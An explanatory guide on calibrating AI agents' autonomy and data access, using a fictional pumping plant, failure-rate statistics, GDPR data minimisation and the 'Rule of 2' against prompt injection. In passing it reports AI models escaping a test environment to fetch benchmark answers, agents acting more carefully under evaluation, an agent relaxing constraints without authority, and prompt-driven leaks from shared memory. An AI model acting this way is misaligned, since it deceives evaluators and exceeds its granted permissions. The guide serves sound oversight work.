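| Reading data | A leak of plant data | No, once the data has left | Very little | Low, but higher if the agent can also send data out | A3 without approval, on a copy outside the control network |
| Opening work orders | Wasted labour and parts | Yes, until work starts | Hours | About 2% | A3 without approval, with one exception |
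| Changing a setting within a narrow band | Extra wear and energy use | The setting, but not the wear | Minutes to hours | About 2% in normal conditions, unknown in others | A3, with an engineer's approval each time |
| Changing a setting freely | A wrecked pump or lost supply | No | Possibly seconds | Unknown in abnormal conditions | A2, proposals only |

The agent gets fairly high latitude to read data because reading cannot affect the pumps, provided the plant sends the data out and gives the agent no connection back into the control network. How much data the agent needs is a separate decision. The agent keeps its current latitude over work orders because a maintenance worker sees each one before anything happens to a pump.

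Within the narrow band, the managers get part of what they asked for. The agent may send an approved setting directly to the controller, so the engineer doesn't have to enter it by hand. But this gives the agent access to the controllers, so the plant should allow it only if the controllers reject values outside the band and any unapproved change. Otherwise, the action should stay at A2. Once the agent's record provides enough evidence, a reasonable next step would be to drop the approval requirement within the band during normal conditions.

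The plant should refuse the request to let the agent change settings freely. Those changes would be irreversible and unsupervised, which puts them at A4, and an agent rated C3 has a ceiling of A3. A more capable model would have a higher ceiling, but the plant should still refuse because a wrong setting could wreck a pump within seconds.

Finally, the plant checks the combinations. A work order may take the standby pump out of service while a new setting increases the load on the running pump. Each change can be sensible on its own, but together they leave the plant without a spare when the remaining pump is working hardest. Parisel's method would probably miss this, because the pumps are close together in the hierarchy and the model leaves out physical safety. An engineer who knows the plant is more likely to notice. The table therefore includes an exception for work orders. A person must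 approve any order that takes a pump out of service, and the controllers should reject any increase from the agent while the standby pump is out.

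## How much evidence justifies giving an AI system more latitude?

Before the pumping plant drops the approval requirement within the narrow band, it has to decide how good the agent's record must be. In a July notice about AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, but it gives no numbers. Statistical methods can provide some, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

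The plant first has to define a failure. Most of the agent's roughly 4 mistakes a week would do little harm, so the plant counts only actions that would have done serious harm, such as damaging a pump, if nobody had stopped them. This includes proposals that an engineer rejected, because nobody will catch such proposals once the approval requirement is gone.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of failing on every action, and that the actions are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance of getting through one action without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n actions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

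(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If an AI agent completes n tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. The approximation works well when n is above 30. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

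If the record contains one failure, the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one must equal 5%. For a small p and a large n, this gives e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 4.7. The table shows how large a record the pumping plant would need to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Failures in the record | Upper bound on the rate | Actions needed | Weeks at 200 actions a week |
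|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 235 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 315 |

The plant would need almost three years without a failure, and a single failure would add more than a year and a half.

Abnormal conditions need a separate count. To support a failure rate below 1% in those conditions, the plant needs about 300 cases without a failure, which takes 100 weeks at 3 cases a week. Even 1% is a loose standard, because it would mean 0.03 failures a week in abnormal conditions alone, more than the 0.02 a week that a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows for all 200 weekly actions.

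An agent can also meet the target and still not produce a clean record. The earlier figures for unchecked settings imply one damaged pump per 25,000 actions, which is well within the target. Over 30,000 actions, an agent with that rate would fail 1.2 times on average and have about a 30% chance of a clean record. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 74% chance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the same point about business agents: an error rate far below the organisation's tolerance is easier to certify than one that barely meets it.

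### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes that each action's outcome is independent, but outcomes often share a cause. One faulty sensor could make the agent propose wrong settings for a whole afternoon, and a calm afternoon could make all its proposals easy. If the 200 weekly actions came in groups of four that always succeeded or failed together, the plant would get only 50 independent results a week and need 600 weeks instead of 150. Outcomes also cluster in practice. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark in which attackers try to make payment agents transfer money, a single session supplied 47.9% of the outcomes on three of the levels.

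If an assessor doubts that test runs are independent, a long clean record can lower confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants assurance that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the runs are independent, every clean run raises the assessor's confidence. If the assessor suspects at all that results come in streaks, confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long clean record begins to suggest that the test cases are too easy or that failures are going undetected. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than one with none, since isolated failures are evidence against streaks. Salako and Zhao calculate the worst case, meaning the least confidence that the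 evidence can justify, so an assessor with better reasons for confidence may end up with more.

Easy cases can also make up most of the record. Only 40 of the agent's 200 weekly actions are pump settings, and thousands of correct work orders are little evidence that it sets pumps correctly. If the plant counted only settings, it would need 750 weeks, or more than 14 years, to reach 30,000. A clean record of 150 weeks would include just 450 abnormal cases, so the agent could still be failing in 1 of every 150 such cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. A plant can do the same with operating conditions.

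An AI system can be much less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, reanalysed twelve benchmarks of agents that work with maps and satellite images. In one on disasters, the best of five agents was 7 percentage points less accurate than an expert's solution on tasks that took two or three tool calls, and 56 points less accurate on tasks that took eleven or more. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an older model, GPT-4o, that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine easier questions for every harder one would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

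Unnoticed failures weaken the record too. If the plant notices only half of its failures, a clean record supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so the plant needs 300 weeks instead of 150 to support the same bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Recorded successes can also be misleading. In one comparison that Angelidis and colleagues examined, an agent framework scored 79.7% for task success, although only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a language model wrote the reference solutions and an agent may reach a good result by another route. Still, a plant should not count an action as a success just because it is logged as "completed".

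The log also has to record the kind of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. At the pumping plant, an unnecessary slowdown and a missed overload should be separate entries.

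### When the model changes

At the current pace of releases, a plant that kept its agent up to date would replace the model several times in 150 weeks. How much of the old model's record still counts after a replacement is an open question, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) analyze a simpler change in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They imagine a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and now has to drive in summer. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, they find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace only about 120 clean summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

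The car's software stays the same throughout, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Their figure therefore can't be used to decide how much of an old language model's record should count toward a new one's. Until someone produces a defensible way to calculate that, the plant should restart its count when the model changes, and use the old record only to help decide whether a new trial is worth starting.

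Tests can make a system look better than it normally is if the agent behaves more carefully under evaluation, or worse if the usual safeguards are off. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an OpenAI test, run with those safeguards deliberately switched off, in which AI models left their intended test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution to the benchmark. A deployer should therefore test with the permissions and safeguards that the live system will have, and with cases that look as much like ordinary work as possible.

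### Rare conditions instead of running hours

In *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents that help run energy systems, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should earn more autonomy through its performance in rare operating conditions, not through the number of hours it has run. The problem, as they summarise it, is that an agent earns autonomy in normal conditions but has to justify it in rare ones.

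One AI agent decides which optimisation problem to solve before it calls the software that solves it. Sometimes the problem has no solution because the limits on the system conflict. The agent may then relax one of those limits, possibly without the authority to do so. This error is hard to detect because later checks compare the result with the changed problem. Operating data from hours when a solution existed, however many there are, would provide no evidence about how the agent chooses what to do when the limits conflict.

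Running hours also become weaker evidence as the agent changes. It builds up a memory and gains tools, so after 10,000 hours it is no longer the agent that started. Zhang and colleagues would recheck the autonomy level whenever the memory or tools change. They want evidence from rare conditions that the agent's choices reflect the physical importance of each limit before it may relax limits in the problems it poses. They require every intermediate state to stay within the limits before it may carry out a sequence of switching steps within a set range, because a sequence can pass through an unsafe state and still end in a safe one. For the highest autonomy level, they also require drills in which staff take over.

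The pumping plant's figures support the argument, since 98.5% of the agent's actions occur in normal conditions and a count of running hours would consist almost entirely of those. But Zhang and colleagues have not tested their framework. They present its failure modes as predictions, because the existing prototypes run only on simulators, and they do not specify how many rare cases are enough. Running hours are still useful because they reveal small, frequent errors and sometimes produce an abnormal condition that nobody had thought to list.

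Waiting for rare conditions to occur is also slow. If the plant has ten kinds of abnormal condition and wants 300 clean cases of each, collecting all 3,000 would take 1,000 weeks, so the plant has to get some of its evidence in other ways.

### Running the agent in parallel

In parallel running, also called shadow mode, the agent works on real cases while people make the decisions, and its output has no effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends this because it exposes missing data, fragile connections to other software and corrections that employees had been making without anyone noticing.

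The comparison is more informative if people decide before they see the agent's answer. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes this kind of blind comparison and counts every disagreement as a case that needs a human. The system goes live only if the share of agreements reaches a target. At the pumping plant, the engineer sees each proposal before judging it, so some approvals may reflect trust in the agent more than an independent check. Blind comparison removes that problem, but it doesn't show who was right. The engineer may be wrong, or both may have relied on the same faulty sensor. Somebody therefore has to investigate the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

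Parallel running can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the agent. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with their driving monitor. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from logs and simulation, so the answer depends on the simulation model. Parallel running also doesn't shorten the wait, because abnormal cases still come at 3 a week. There is also little evidence of how well parallel running works for agents. Angelidis and colleagues report that nobody has published a parallel-running study of an agent in their field, satellite observation.

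They also propose replay, a much faster method in which the agent works through past emergencies using only the information available at the time, and assessors compare its output with what analysts delivered. If abnormal conditions were as common in the past as now, ten years of plant records would contain roughly 1,500 cases, and replaying all of them without a failure would support an estimated failure rate below 0.2%. The plant would have to hide the later records from the agent, which can normally read all ten years and could otherwise look up what the engineers did. *READY or Not* (2026) describes replaying saved runs to compare rules for when an agent should hand a case to a person, without running the agent again for each rule.

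### Simulated faults and hardware rigs

Engineers can also create rare conditions, for example by giving the agent false sensor readings or simulating a blocked valve. A simulator may run 300 such cases in a day.

GeoBenchX, a 2025 benchmark included in the analysis by Angelidis and colleagues, has a simple version of this test, in which 79 of 202 mapping tasks have no solution. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but recognised only 17% of the impossible ones, whereas o4-mini recognised 90%. Both models are now old, and the two scores were not significantly related across the eight models tested. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on ordinary tasks and poorly on those where something is missing.

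Simulated faults are good for finding weaknesses, but they don't directly give a failure rate, because engineers deliberately choose difficult cases. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

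To estimate the agent's failure rate in real abnormal conditions, the plant has to weight the simulated results by how often each condition occurs in operation. Suppose half the simulated cases are power dips, in which the agent fails 4% of the time, and half are sensor faults, in which it never fails. The raw failure rate is 2%. If power dips make up a tenth of real abnormal conditions and sensor faults make up the rest, the weighted rate is 0.4%.

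The weighting cannot correct for errors in how the simulator represents the plant. If the simulator leaves out seal wear, 300 clean cases provide no evidence about seals. Zhang and colleagues list the gap between simulated and real plants among the failures they predict, and warn that an agent may itself choose which simulation to rely on.

A hardware test rig closes part of this gap by connecting the agent to real controllers, with a spare or simulated pump behind them. It can show whether commands arrive in time, whether the controller rejects values outside the band, and whether the fallback to manual or conventional automatic operation works. It can't reproduce years of wear, the pressure in pipes shared with other pumps, or the reactions of a busy night shift. For the narrow band, though, a rig test may be stronger evidence than many weeks of clean operation, because a limit enforced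 by the controller holds no matter what the agent proposes.

### Trial grants

A plant can also grant the new latitude on a few pumps for a limited time and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far a clean record justifies such an extension. Their main example is self-driving cars, which would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than average US drivers. They therefore ask only how likely the system is to get through the next period without an accident.

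Let P be the confidence, before the trial, that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Let x be the chance that a system with such a fault would have got through the trial cleanly, and let k be the length of the next period as a multiple of the trial. The chance of no accident in the next period is then

[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, the chance that a faulty system would get through the trial without an accident, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no accident in the next period. A very dangerous fault would probably have shown up already, and a very mild one probably won't show up soon, so the worst case lies in between. If P, the probability before the trial that the system has no fault, is 82% and the next period is as long as the trial, the worst x is about 0.48 and the chance of no accident is 95%.

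The table gives the paper's results for 95% confidence, applied to a trial of 50 clean weeks.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Next period as a multiple of the trial | Extension after 50 clean weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 10 weeks |
| 72% | 0.5 | 25 weeks |
| 82% | 1 | 50 weeks |
| 92% | 5 | 250 weeks |

These periods assume the number of pumps stays the same. If the plant doubled its pumps, the agent would use up a 50-week extension in 25 weeks. The same reasoning could apply to aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that test flights cannot provide enough confidence for the whole life of an aircraft type, but may provide enough for a small fleet's first six months, and that the record from those months then supports the next six.

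The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which is a judgement. Raising it from 82% to 92% makes the extension five times as long. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous faults, and there is even less reason to assume this of a language model that can change settings freely. Tight limits make the assumption easier to defend, because the plant then needs to be confident only that nothing the agent can do within the band, on those pumps and in normal conditions, would cause serious harm. A rig test of the controllers can support that.

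The plant can also accept a higher failure rate within the band than where a mistake might wreck a pump. If it counts noticeable extra wear as a failure and accepts a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 clean settings, or 75 weeks at 40 a week. It could start a trial on two pumps sooner, after a clean replay and a rig test, provided any serious failure automatically restores the approval requirement. A successful trial would still provide no evidence about settings outside the band.

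## When is an AI system allowed to use too much data?

An AI system has too much data when it can read, keep or learn from material that its task doesn't need. Both the kind and the amount of data matter. The pumping plant's 5,000 sensor channels produce far more data than a list of employees' home addresses, but the list could do more harm if misused. According to *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers the types, categories and level of detail of personal data as well as its volume.

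Which sources the agent combines and how long it keeps records also matter. Two sources that are harmless separately can be revealing when combined, and a record that the agent needs this week may be useless in five years. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of using AI to detect unusual events in video, distinguishes reducing the breadth of data from reducing its depth, for example by using fewer records. At the plant, reducing breadth would mean using fewer sensor channels, and reducing depth would mean using less than ten years of maintenance records.

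### What excess data can do

An intruder who takes over an agent can usually read whatever the agent can read. CISA and its partners warn that gathering plant data in one place is risky because attackers can use it to plan more precise damage. They prioritize protecting engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams, which stays valuable for years. The theft of one network diagram may therefore be worse than the theft of millions of old temperature readings.

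Records that look harmless can also reveal sensitive facts. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* that linking a private set of film ratings to a public one has made it possible to identify people. Agents can draw such conclusions quickly and in large numbers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent may infer and use information that the law protects more strictly, such as health data, even when its purpose has nothing to do with health. The pumping-plant agent could compare shift rosters with the initials on work orders and conclude that a technician is often ill, though neither source mentions illness.

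CISA and its partners say that process measurements retained in a trained model may reveal intellectual property or patterns of activity. Deleting the original readings does not remove what the model has learned from them, which is much harder to undo. An agent's memory can also expose data. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores past cases in one shared memory. A customer who writes the right prompts might get the agent to reveal something about another customer.

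### How extra material can make answers worse

A language model works from its context, the text it receives along with the question. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. More context can supply a missing fact, but it can also make the model worse at finding the relevant one.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models to see whether the amount of extra text or its content causes the trouble. Each context contained one statement that gave the secret code of an object, such as a river, and the model had to supply that code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral text, such as random words, or statements of the same form that gave codes for various objects.

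With neutral text, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. With statements of the same form, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the same object a different code. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when nothing contradicted the correct statement, and 25% to 52% when something did.

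The likely explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its context. If s is the score that the model gives the right statement, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of everything else, the right statement's share of attention is

e^s / (e^s + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If 1,000 unrelated items each have one ten-thousandth of the right statement's weight, together they have a tenth of its weight, and the right statement keeps about 91% of the attention. Three near-copies, each with the same weight as the right statement, would reduce its share to 25%. Liu found that the measured share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models' answers worsened, whereas length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly. The main results come from one artificial task and models far smaller than those in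 most commercial agents.

Ten years of the plant's maintenance records probably contain several values for the same thing, such as the correct pressure for a pump before and after a repair. If the result holds for larger models, an outdated value in the same format as the current one could mislead the agent more than hundreds of pages about a different pump. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also reports that records in the same format lowered accuracy even though the right evidence was still present. Its tests included larger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but 35% of the calls to Claude failed, so the results may leave out the hardest cases.

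Researchers disagree about whether a long input by itself makes a model less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues put irrelevant text between the facts and the question in tests of maths, general knowledge and programming (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025). At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they hid the irrelevant text from the models and kept only the distance between the facts and the question.

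Liu repeated that procedure and argues that the gap itself causes the loss, because such gaps never occur in training. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 percentage points when the filler was hidden and none when it was visible. But Liu also found that about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the same model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. So length may still hurt reasoning, even if it has little effect on a model's ability to find a fact.

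Recent commercial models differ in how much accuracy they lose on longer inputs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over large networks of facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. On Word files in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 fell from 83% on files of up to ten pages to 39% on those of more than 30, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell only from 96% to 88%. The longer files may have come with harder questions, so length is not necessarily the cause.

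Training can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and that training on such cases reduced the drop to 10%. A context length that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, so a deployer has to test its own agent.

Cutting the wrong material can also do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models artificial tasks with many dependent steps. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster when an agent had only a shortened history of its own work. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, reports that a search tool helps when it returns a compact set of evidence but can hurt when it misses a page needed for the answer. At the plant, the safest records to cut first are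 duplicates and superseded values, not the agent's notes on its current job.

### The legal test for personal data

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of its processing. Lawyers call this data minimisation. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same wording. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) mention fines of hundreds of millions of dollars for violations.

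Biega and colleagues explain the three conditions. Data is adequate if there is enough of it for the purpose, so a company may have to process more data, for instance about a group that its records under-represent. Relevance rules out data with no real connection to the purpose, such as a shopper's date of birth in most product recommendations. If a company could get similarly good results with less personal data, it probably can't claim that the rest is necessary.

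The GDPR also forbids gathering as much personal data as possible in case it becomes useful later, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains. A separate principle forbids storing the data for longer than necessary. How much detail is necessary can depend on who receives the data. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* suggests that an academic research group can typically receive more detail than an international insurance company.

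Regulators have started to apply these principles to agents. The AEPD describes an agent that has to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which would expose everybody else on it, or it could ask the organiser about that employee. The AEPD points out that a person doing the job would have the same choice. Whether a person or an agent does it, the amount of data used depends on the design of the task and on the instructions.

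The ICO similarly says that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and it compares control of that access to least privilege. The ICO's January 2026 report is expressly not "guidance", as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes, but the underlying law is still binding.

Some of the people the ICO consulted want agents to have wide access to data from the start, because context helps them learn and perform better. Others would expand access gradually, once a system has shown that it works. An agent that can't see the relevant record may give a bad answer, but that doesn't show that any particular source helps. Gradual access lets a company find out which sources help before the agent can read everything.

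The law doesn't specify how much data is "necessary". *Only Whats Necessary* notes that legal texts leave room for interpretation and that machine-learning systems usually have no direct way to measure whether data is adequate, relevant or necessary. A company therefore has to set its own measure and be able to defend it.

### What protects plant data

The GDPR's minimisation rule covers only personal data. It applies to the names in the pumping plant's maintenance records, but not to a pressure reading that relates to no identifiable person. An alarm response time may become personal data once the roster shows who was on duty. Removing names reduces the problem, but Biega and colleagues caution that true anonymisation is often hard in practice.

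For the rest, the plant relies mainly on its own access rules, its contracts with vendors and voluntary guidance. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out where an AI model's training data is stored, keep it under the organisation's control, and manage who can view or change it. They also advise operators to know how vendors use the data, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access, and to remember that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government. The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, above all those that outside parties host or control.

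Many limits on data use belong in the contract. An operator may not want a vendor to train AI on its operating data, so the agencies recommend an explicit data usage policy that covers where the data is kept, how it is transmitted, and how the vendor encrypts and stores it. Operators can also ask whether the product works on site without a continuous connection to the vendor. Reviewers should check the policy again after each product update, because an update can add an AI feature that sends data somewhere new.

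The volume of data does matter in one practical way, because gathering it uses network bandwidth. In the agencies' fictional project to predict generator failures, gathering data may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. The project also requires a log of all access to the collected data.

The agencies recommend using less data, but they also want AI models to have comprehensive, high-quality data. They warn that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture, and a plant that kept only typical readings might discard those cases. The guidance does not explain how to decide how much data is enough.

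### Five tests for a reviewer

Regulators' advice and published research suggest five questions for judging a data allowance:

1. **Purpose:** Does each source have a stated purpose?
2. **Use:** Did the agent use it?
3. **Removal:** Does performance fall without it?
4. **Leak:** What would the company lose if the data got out?
5. **Combination:** Does one agent have private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out?

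No law requires the tests in this form. None is enough alone, because each has a weakness.

#### Purpose and use

For the purpose test, the reviewer lists every source the agent can reach and asks the owner which task needs each one. The answer has to be specific. Biega and colleagues note that "improving user experience" is generally too vague for the GDPR, and the AEPD adds that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself. At the plant, the owner could answer "predicting bearing failures in the main pumps" but not "supporting the maintenance agent".

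Different steps of a task may need different data. In the AEPD's example of an agent that answers email, checking the grammar doesn't require the recipient's name, and sending the message requires the name but no analysis of the text. The pumping-plant agent needs vibration readings to detect a failing bearing and a technician's name to assign the repair. The plant can give each step only the data it needs.

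An owner can think of a purpose for almost any data, so the purpose test may exclude too little. It can also exclude too much, because machine learning is meant to find patterns that nobody expected. Some enthusiasts for big data have therefore called the requirement of a fixed purpose outdated, though the GDPR keeps it. A stated purpose shows that a data source might help, but the reviewer still needs evidence that it does.

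Access logs supply some of that evidence. For the use test, the reviewer compares what the agent may read with what it actually read over a set period. If it opened maintenance records from only three of the ten available years, access to the other seven needs a better justification. The logs can be misleading, because an agent may load a source automatically and ignore it, so a log entry doesn't prove that the source was useful.

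Rarely used data may also matter in an emergency. If a certain emergency happens once every five years on average, a year of logs has only about an 18% chance of including one, so in most years the records that the agent would need look useless. The ICO describes agents that ask a person before they open certain information, and the plant could handle old records this way instead of removing access to them. This works only if somebody can answer in time, so data for an emergency that develops within minutes should stay available.

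#### Removal

In the removal test, the company removes a data source and measures how much worse the system performs. Biega and colleagues proposed the underlying idea in 2020. They defined "necessary" in terms of performance, so a system should use the smallest amount of data that keeps the loss of quality within a tolerance, λ. This limit applies to the average loss across all users or, in a stricter version, to the loss for each user.

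The researchers tested this on film recommendations, using about 170,000 ratings from some 2,500 people. For 30% of these people, they gave the system only a few of each person's ratings and had it predict others they had held back. With all the available ratings, one of the two algorithms had a typical error of 0.915 rating points. With 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, the error was 0.963, about 5% higher.

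The choice of data mattered as much as the amount. The error was 1.013 with seven random ratings per person, but 0.966 with ratings of the seven most frequently rated films, which was almost as good as with 15 random ratings. Although the average loss was small, some individuals had substantial losses. The plant could have the same problem if a cut in data barely changed the agent's average accuracy but made it miss every fault on one pump.

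*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) uses scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as the amount of data grows, to decide when to stop collecting because more data would add little. This method suits a system that is still gathering data. The pumping plant already has ten years of records, so removing data is the more practical test.

Suppose the plant has records of 100 past faults, and the agent detects all of them with its full data. The engineers hide 4,000 of the 5,000 channels and run the agent on the same faults again, and it misses one. The observed loss is 1%, but 100 faults is a small sample, and the calculation used earlier for failure rates gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%. The table shows the verdict under two tolerances. All the figures are invented.

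| Faults missed out of 100 | Upper bound on the loss | Tolerance of 5% | Tolerance of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | 4.7% | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | 6.3% | Fail | Fail |

With a 2% tolerance, a test on 100 faults can't pass even if the agent misses none. The plant would need about 150 faults with no misses, or 235 with one. Failing the test with only 100 faults and no misses means the plant has too little evidence to remove the channels safely, but they may still be unnecessary.

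The engineers should choose the tolerance before they see the result, and base it on how much harm a missed fault could do. If the plant has 20 detectable faults a year, missing 5% more of them would mean one extra missed fault a year. That may be acceptable for clogged filters but not for a breaking shaft, so the plant may need a separate test for each serious kind of fault.

The removal test's main weakness is that it covers only faults in the sample. If a certain fault makes up 1% of all faults, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 past faults includes no example of it, and the 4,000 channels might be the only ones that show it. The test also starts with faults the agent already detects, so it doesn't count false alarms or faults the agent might find more easily with less data. The engineers should record both.

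Several mistakes in running the test can distort the result:

- **Removing one source at a time.** If two sensors watch the same bearing, the agent may lose nothing without either one but miss the fault without both.
- **Trying many cuts and keeping the best.** If the plant tried 20 independent cuts, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The engineers should choose the cut on older faults and test it on newer ones.
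- **Forgetting chance variation.** Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA and its partners point out. The agent might miss a fault on a second run even with all its data, so the engineers need such a run for comparison.
- **Hiding inputs from an old model.** A predictive model that learned from 5,000 channels may fail simply because 4,000 are blank. The plant should retrain it on the remaining 1,000 first.

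#### Leak

For the leak test, the reviewer imagines that an intruder controls the agent, then works out what the intruder could read and how much damage that would do. Staab and colleagues' framework covers both who the adversary is and where in the flow of data a company can minimise. Both matter because each reduction in data protects against only some adversaries. For example, deleting old records protects against an intruder who reads the archive, but not against one who questions a model already trained on them.

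A reviewer can then compare the danger of a leak with the results of the removal test. *Only Whats Necessary* treats privacy leakage as a main criterion alongside performance. If 1,000 channels give the same performance as 2,000 and expose less, the plant should use the 1,000. If the smaller set exposes less but misses more faults, the engineers have to decide how much extra risk of failure the added privacy is worth.

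The plant can also limit how fast the agent reads. Suppose the archive holds 50,000 maintenance records, and the agent looks up about 600 a day. A limit of 1,000 a day would hardly affect its work, but an intruder would need 50 days to copy everything, which gives the plant time to notice. The limit would do little to protect a single valuable network diagram, so the plant should not give the agent access to it.

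The leak test is limited because nobody knows exactly what data is worth to an attacker, or what the attacker could combine it with. Information can also escape without an obvious leak. The AEPD warns that people can sometimes piece together private information from partial answers, response times or metadata. A low leak rating is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

#### Combination

An agent with access to private data becomes much more dangerous if it also reads text from strangers and can send information out. An attacker could then use prompt injection to make it hand over the data. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2", which goes back to a 2021 rule for browser security. An agent may have at most two of three properties at once: it processes uncontrolled input, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts automatically.

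The third property includes both sending data out and making changes inside the organisation, such as rewriting the agent's own memory. If an agent needs uncontrolled input and sensitive data, a person has to supervise its actions. If it needs sensitive data and has to act automatically, the company has to guarantee that its input is sound. If it takes uncontrolled input and acts automatically, it must not have access to sensitive or personal data.

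With the email tool for suppliers, the pumping-plant agent would have all three. The plant could have the agent write drafts for a person to send. It may be better to use a separate email agent that can't read the records and receives only a part number and a quantity, because that protection doesn't depend on a person checking each draft carefully.

A reviewer also has to look for less obvious inputs and exits. If a contractor can type comments into a work order, those comments are untrusted input. If the purchasing software sends text from work orders to suppliers, data can also leave through a work order. Two agents can fail the test together when one reads private data and passes it to another that sends email, so the reviewer should follow the data across agents.

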